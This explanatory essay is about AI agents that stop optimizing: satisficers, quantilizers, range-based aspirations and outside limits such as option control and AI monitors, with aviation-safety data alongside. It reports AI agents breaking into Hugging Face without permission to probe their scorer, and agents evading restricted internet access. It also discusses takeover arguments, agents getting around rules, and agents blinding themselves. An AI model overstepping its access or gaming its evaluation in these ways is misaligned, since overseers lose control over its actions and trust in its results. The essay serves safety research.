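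METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked. Unlike an engineer who adds a spare pump as a safety margin and stays within what the client and the law allow, the agents had no permission to break in.

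## Whether the comparison holds when resources are cheap and agents more capable

Engineers stop adding precautions partly because steel, pumps and their own time cost money. A very capable AI agent might have more disks than it could fill, or run factories that make pumps for almost nothing. If cost is what stops engineers, such an agent would stop much later, or never. The cost-weighing agent described earlier took all ten pumps when they were free, as a maximizer would.

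### How far a falling price moves the stopping point

The cost formula for a building's strength gives a first estimate of how much later the agent would stop. In that example, each unit of strength cost $10,000 and made failure ten times less likely, and a failure cost $50 million. Here only the price changes:

| Price of a unit | Units bought | Chance of failure | Total spent on strength |
|---|---|---|---|
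| $10,000 | 4.06 | 1 in 11,500 | $40,600 |
| $100 | 6.06 | 1 in 1.15 million | $606 |
| $1 | 8.06 | 1 in 115 million | $8.06 |
| 1 cent | 10.06 | 1 in 11.5 billion | 10 cents |

At a millionth of the original price, the designer buys ten units instead of four and spends far less in total. An agent that maximizes its probability of success and still had $40,600 would spend it all on about four million units. The two agents therefore become easier to tell apart as the price falls, provided an observer can see how much money each leaves unspent.

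The result depends on how quickly extra precautions reduce the chance of failure. If doubling the number of units only halves that chance, the designer buys about 71 units at $10,000 each and about 71,000 at a cent each. The total cost still falls, but a thousand times as many units could take up a lot of space and material. Bostrom's paperclip maker may face similarly slow returns when it searches for obscure ways it could have failed.

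If the price is exactly zero, the formula gives no stopping point, so it matters whether anything is ever free to the agent and what the agent counts as a cost.

### What happened when flying got safer

Air travel offers a long record of what people do as safety technology improves and societies get richer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and his co-author Jan Reig Torra calculated how many passengers boarded a commercial flight for each one who died in an accident or attack. MIT News gives the worldwide figures in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*:

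| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Flying became about 39 times safer. At the latest rate, someone who took one flight a day could expect to fly for about 37,500 years before dying on one. Barnett says the risk has kept falling by about 7% a year, though people might expect it to reach a minimum.

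The safety factor for aircraft structures stayed at 1.5 throughout, so the safety gains came from other sources. Barnett suggests they came from collision-avoidance systems, training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Someone who looked only at the structural rule would have concluded that aviation's caution had not changed in fifty years.

It is harder to say whether the risk has now levelled off. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. But IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) also gives "fatality risk", which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. The five-year average of this measure fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and has stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 since.

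That could be a floor, or it could be chance. In 2017, according to Barnett's slides *Airline Safety* (2019), seven people died among four billion passengers. In 2025, 394 people died on board, over three-quarters of them in two crashes. When accidents are this rare, a few can hide or imitate a trend. The safest countries also seem to have kept improving. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) reports one death per 33.1 million boardings for them in 2008–2017, and the later study reports about one per 80 million for a slightly different group in 2018–2022.

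The objection is partly right. The level of risk people accept has changed since 1970, and a prudent agent should be more cautious than today's engineers when precautions are cheap. Its owner should not conclude that it is a maximizer just because it takes more precautions than people would.

The airlines' record also shows that people can overshoot a target without being maximizers. In the late 1990s the FAA aimed to cut the fatality rate on US passenger flights by 80% by 2007. Barnett (2019) compared 1994–1996 with 2007–2015 and found that the risk of death per flight had fallen by 95%. Luck may explain some of the difference. Another possible explanation is that a satisficer, like Simon's house seller, can raise its target when the old one proves easy to reach.

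IATA says the goal is still zero accidents and zero deaths, which sounds like a maximizer's goal, but the industry and governments do less than a maximizer would. Only an end to flying would guarantee zero accidents, and airlines kept flying even through the pandemic. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that infections on aircraft in that period led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide. Only 63% of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 produced reports that met international obligations, although those reports are one of the cheaper ways to prevent the next crash.

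### Costs that remain when disks are free

One reply to the objection is that resources always have other uses, since another department may later need a disk that is idle today. This reply works for an agent that cares about the other department or whose owner charges it for the disk. It fails for an agent whose only goal is to keep the archive readable, because that agent gives up nothing by using a disk that has no other use in protecting the archive.

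Precautions can also harm other people. Each extra copy of the customer records is another that somebody could steal. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking and a leak would cost the customers $1 million, so that each copy carries $10 of expected harm. The second copy prevents $99.90 of expected loss and is still worth making, but the third prevents only about 10 cents. An agent that counts the customers' losses would therefore stop at two copies, even if disks cost nothing.

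LessWrong's page on mild optimization warns that an agent told to keep its side effects low might try as hard as possible to push its impact towards zero, with strange results. It recommends also limiting the agent's effort, so that the agent gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it.

An operator can also give the agent a target, as the manager did in the pump example. The satisficer there stopped at two pumps even when they were free.

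### Why a threshold may not be enough

Extreme plans can also pass a threshold, as the earlier 95% example showed, so a satisficer needs a second rule for choosing among the plans that pass. Choosing the cheapest plan works while extra precautions add to the cost, but if ten pumps cost the same as two, the rule no longer favours two. A designer may also find it just as easy to write a program that picks the best plan on its list as one that picks any good plan.

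One especially troublesome plan, which Armstrong described in 2011, is for the satisficer to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always chooses the action with the highest expected score, so its expected score is at least as high as that of a satisficer with the same goal. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, a maximizer that took over would reach it too. When that plan is complicated and the conversion is simple, converting is the easier way to succeed.

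Suppose an agent accepts any option that yields at least nine paperclips in expectation. It could make nine itself or start a program that makes as many as possible, with an expected output of a million, and both would meet its threshold. Commenters on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would itself satisfy the agent. This shows that a satisficer would find the conversion acceptable, which is a weaker claim than the title's. Whether it converts depends on how it chooses among acceptable options.

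An obvious fix is to require that the agent's expected score never later fall below the threshold, but Armstrong pointed out that an agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, since no new information could then lower its estimate. The archive agent could similarly ignore reports of failed disks.

A better repair is to set an upper limit as well. One commenter proposed an agent that succeeds only if its expected number of paperclips is between eight and eleven. This agent can make nine, but it has to reject the program that makes a million. Armstrong's 2017 post *Agents that don't become maximisers* gives other counterexamples, which are also agents for which a higher expected score is not always better.

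An agent required to keep the chance of opening the archive between 99.99% and 99.9999% might, oddly, have to delete a copy to stay under the upper limit if somebody else made too many. The agent with an exact 97% target had a worse version of this problem, which a wide range makes less likely.

### Whether trained restraint would last

Armstrong's argument matters in practice only if becoming or building a maximizer is easy. It isn't easy for an agent that copies files, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to become easy. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine a lazy person who could create a hard-working servant. Even someone who didn't mind work and only wanted the job done might find building the servant just as easy as doing the job.

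They give several reasons to expect that developers could not train this away. One is that AI companies profit from tenacious agents and would not want to penalize them for trying hard. Another is their prediction that even a large international effort to do so would produce only "a surface patch". The agent might avoid overdoing things in training, then lose its restraint as developers pushed it towards problems as hard as curing cancer, or as it modified itself.

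Their central reason is that "push the world in this direction" seems to them a simpler and more stable rule for planning than one that says to push a little, stop at the right point, and never build anything that pushes harder. They also extend the cheap-resources objection to motives, arguing that people are lazy because acting takes effort, not because they are easily satisfied. A lazy person offered a reliable genie might well ask it to wipe out malaria.

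The commercial reason is at least incomplete, because computation costs money and the developers of two of the models in Sun and colleagues' study already penalized its use during training. But that pressure would weaken as computation became cheaper. The central reason rests on what Yudkowsky and Soares consider a recurring lesson of research on the problem, and they cite no experiment in which a capable agent lost its restraint.

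The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, writing for himself shortly before he joined Anthropic. He accepts that extreme optimization of slightly wrong goals would be disastrous. But he says the book concludes too quickly that an AI with some ambition would try to take over the world. Its dislike of certain actions, or its aversion to failing, could outweigh that ambition. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, which need not be true of AI systems with intermediate abilities.

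Carlsmith also thinks restraint could work as a rule about an AI's own actions rather than as an outcome to optimize. An honest person avoids lying but does not try to minimize the total number of lies. Similarly, an AI could check whether each action follows its instructions, including an instruction not to build another agent that ignores them. Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will tend to maximize something consistent, because inconsistent ones can lose out through a series of bad trades. Carlsmith doubts that those losses are large enough to turn agents into consistent maximizers.

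Carlsmith concedes the main difficulty, which is that an agent working hard towards a distant goal has a reason to get around any rule in its way, and may find a harmful route that the rule does not mention. For example, an archive agent forbidden to build a maximizer might rent one. He takes some comfort from how well current systems' good behaviour carries over to new situations, but he calls relying on the restraint of smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives "extremely dangerous".

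Other replies criticize how the book argues. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) titled theirs *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system.

Carlsmith has the better case for agents that people can still limit from outside. For an agent that could redesign itself easily and secretly, Yudkowsky and Soares may be right, and nobody can test that in advance. Researchers could test a weaker version now by training a model to stop after a sensible number of backups, training it further on harder tasks without mentioning backups, and checking whether its stopping point moved. A change would support the "surface patch" prediction, though the lack of one would be weak evidence about a superintelligence.

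### Doing what an ordinary agent might do

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed another kind of limit in *Quantilizers*, a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes a maximizer that has the goal of making money on the stock market, without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer begins with a baseline, a list of the actions an ordinary agent might take and how often it would take each. It ranks them by how well they achieve the goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the ordinary agent would choose it.

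Suppose an invented survey found how administrators protect an archive like the firm's. One in a million seizes other companies' servers and makes thousands of copies, causing $10 million of damage. With *q* set at 10%, the results are:

| Action | Ordinary administrator | Quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Two copies | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Three copies | 9.9999% | 99.999% | 0% |
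| Seizes servers | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 100% |
| Expected damage | $10 | $100 | $10 million |

The quantilizer nearly always makes three copies. Because it discards at most 90% of the baseline, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was. For any kind of damage, even one that nobody thought to include in the goal, this gives

expected damage from the quantilizer ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × expected damage from the ordinary agent

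A smaller *q* gives better results and a weaker guarantee. At *q* = 1 the quantilizer imitates the ordinary agent, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. Ordinary administrators hardly ever build maximizers, so a quantilizer would hardly ever build one either, which helps with Armstrong's problem. *Explained simply*, a LessWrong introduction, describes quantilizers as trading some capability for safety and as still only theoretical.

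The guarantee depends on the quality of the baseline. As *When to use quantilization* explains, the guarantee assumes that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. If ordinary administrators routinely did serious harm that nobody had noticed, the quantilizer could do up to ten times as much.

Engineering practice looks like a good baseline here because engineers have built many bridges and pumping stations, and investigators have studied the failures. A quantilizer that drew on their designs would tend to build like the most cautious tenth of engineers, so it would stop adding safeguards at some point. It would also not adjust for how cheap its own resources were, because the engineers in the baseline chose their designs at the prices they faced.

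However, a code specifies which designs are acceptable, while a quantilizer needs to know how often engineers choose each one. It has nothing to sample for a task that no engineer has done. LessWrong's page adds that a quantilizer will probably not achieve good long-term results if ordinary behaviour is very unlikely to produce them.

Cheap labour also weakens the guarantee, because the guarantee applies to each choice separately and cheap labour allows many more choices. An agent that made a million choices a year like the one in the table would seize servers about ten times a year. Harm can grow faster still when two separate choices are harmful only together, because the combination can become a hundred times as likely as in the baseline. A quantilizer can avoid this by choosing among whole sequences of actions, but that makes the baseline much harder to describe.

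### Aiming for a range

The SatisfIA project states an agent's goals as ranges, which it calls aspirations. In its example, an AI that manages the climate has to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

According to SatisfIA, an aspiration differs from a satisficer's threshold because a satisficer still has a score where higher is better, and only stops short of the maximum. That exposes it to Goodhart's law, that a measure usually stops being a good one when people make it a target. An agent with an aspiration has no score to increase. It also has some freedom in how it reaches its target range, and the project's designs use that freedom to choose safer ways.

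In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the one-goal version works roughly as follows. For each action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected results it could still reach afterwards. It then shifts its target range to fit between those limits, shrinking it if necessary. For example, if the target range is 4 to 6 and an action leaves only 5 to 10 within reach, the target range becomes 5 to 7 after that action. Changing how the agent passes its target range to the next step makes it behave like a quantilizer, but only when there is a single goal.

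The words "in expectation" in the title mean that the aspiration constrains only the average result. An even gamble between three degrees of cooling and five degrees of warming averages one degree of warming. The project's safety criteria might rule out such a gamble, but the aspiration alone does not. A range also doesn't fully remove the problem of Goodhart's law, since an agent could keep the thermometer readings between zero and two degrees without keeping the climate itself in that range.

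Engineers specify a part's size as a range, with a tolerance on either side, but for safety they normally set only a minimum and rely on cost to discourage excess. Cost doesn't discourage an agent with free disks from making too many copies of an archive, but a range, such as two to four copies, would set an upper limit.

### Limits from outside

All these designs are attempts to build the stopping point into the agent, while engineers' limits often come from codes, inspectors and clients. A structural engineer left alone with unlimited free steel might keep adding it. Comparing an AI agent with an engineer may therefore mean comparing a single decision-maker with a whole institution.

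Institutions do seem to make a difference. IATA reports 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 among airlines on its safety-audit register and 2.55 among the rest. But the unaudited airlines mostly fly smaller turboprops, which have more accidents, so audits probably explain only part of the gap. Audits also push airlines towards more caution, whereas an agent that piles up backups would need pressure towards less, which engineers get mainly from budgets.

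A budget in dollars is a poor limit when resources are cheap. A $100 allowance buys 100 copies of the archive at a dollar each, and 10,000 at a cent each. The firm would do better to limit the copies, machines and permissions directly, and have a person approve any exception. Carlsmith calls restricting what an AI can do "option control", and says an AI needs to behave safely only in the environment it is actually in and at its actual level of ability. Such limits help only if agents can't get around them. In Sun and colleagues' tests, agents kept looking for answers online after the researchers had restricted their internet access.

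A building inspector can visit a site a few times, but an agent may take thousands of actions in an hour, so another AI system would probably have to monitor it. Carlsmith suggests using AIs with short-term goals for this, because they have less reason to seek power. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, the two may make the same mistakes. A different model would help, though perhaps less than expected, since agents from different companies made the same geometrical error.

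Engineers also fear lawsuits and want to be hired again. An AI agent may care about neither, but the firm that uses it does, and courts can hold the firm liable, as the court did with the tugs' owners for having no working radios. A firm that had to pay for leaked copies of its customers' records would have a reason to limit the number of copies, however cheap disks became.
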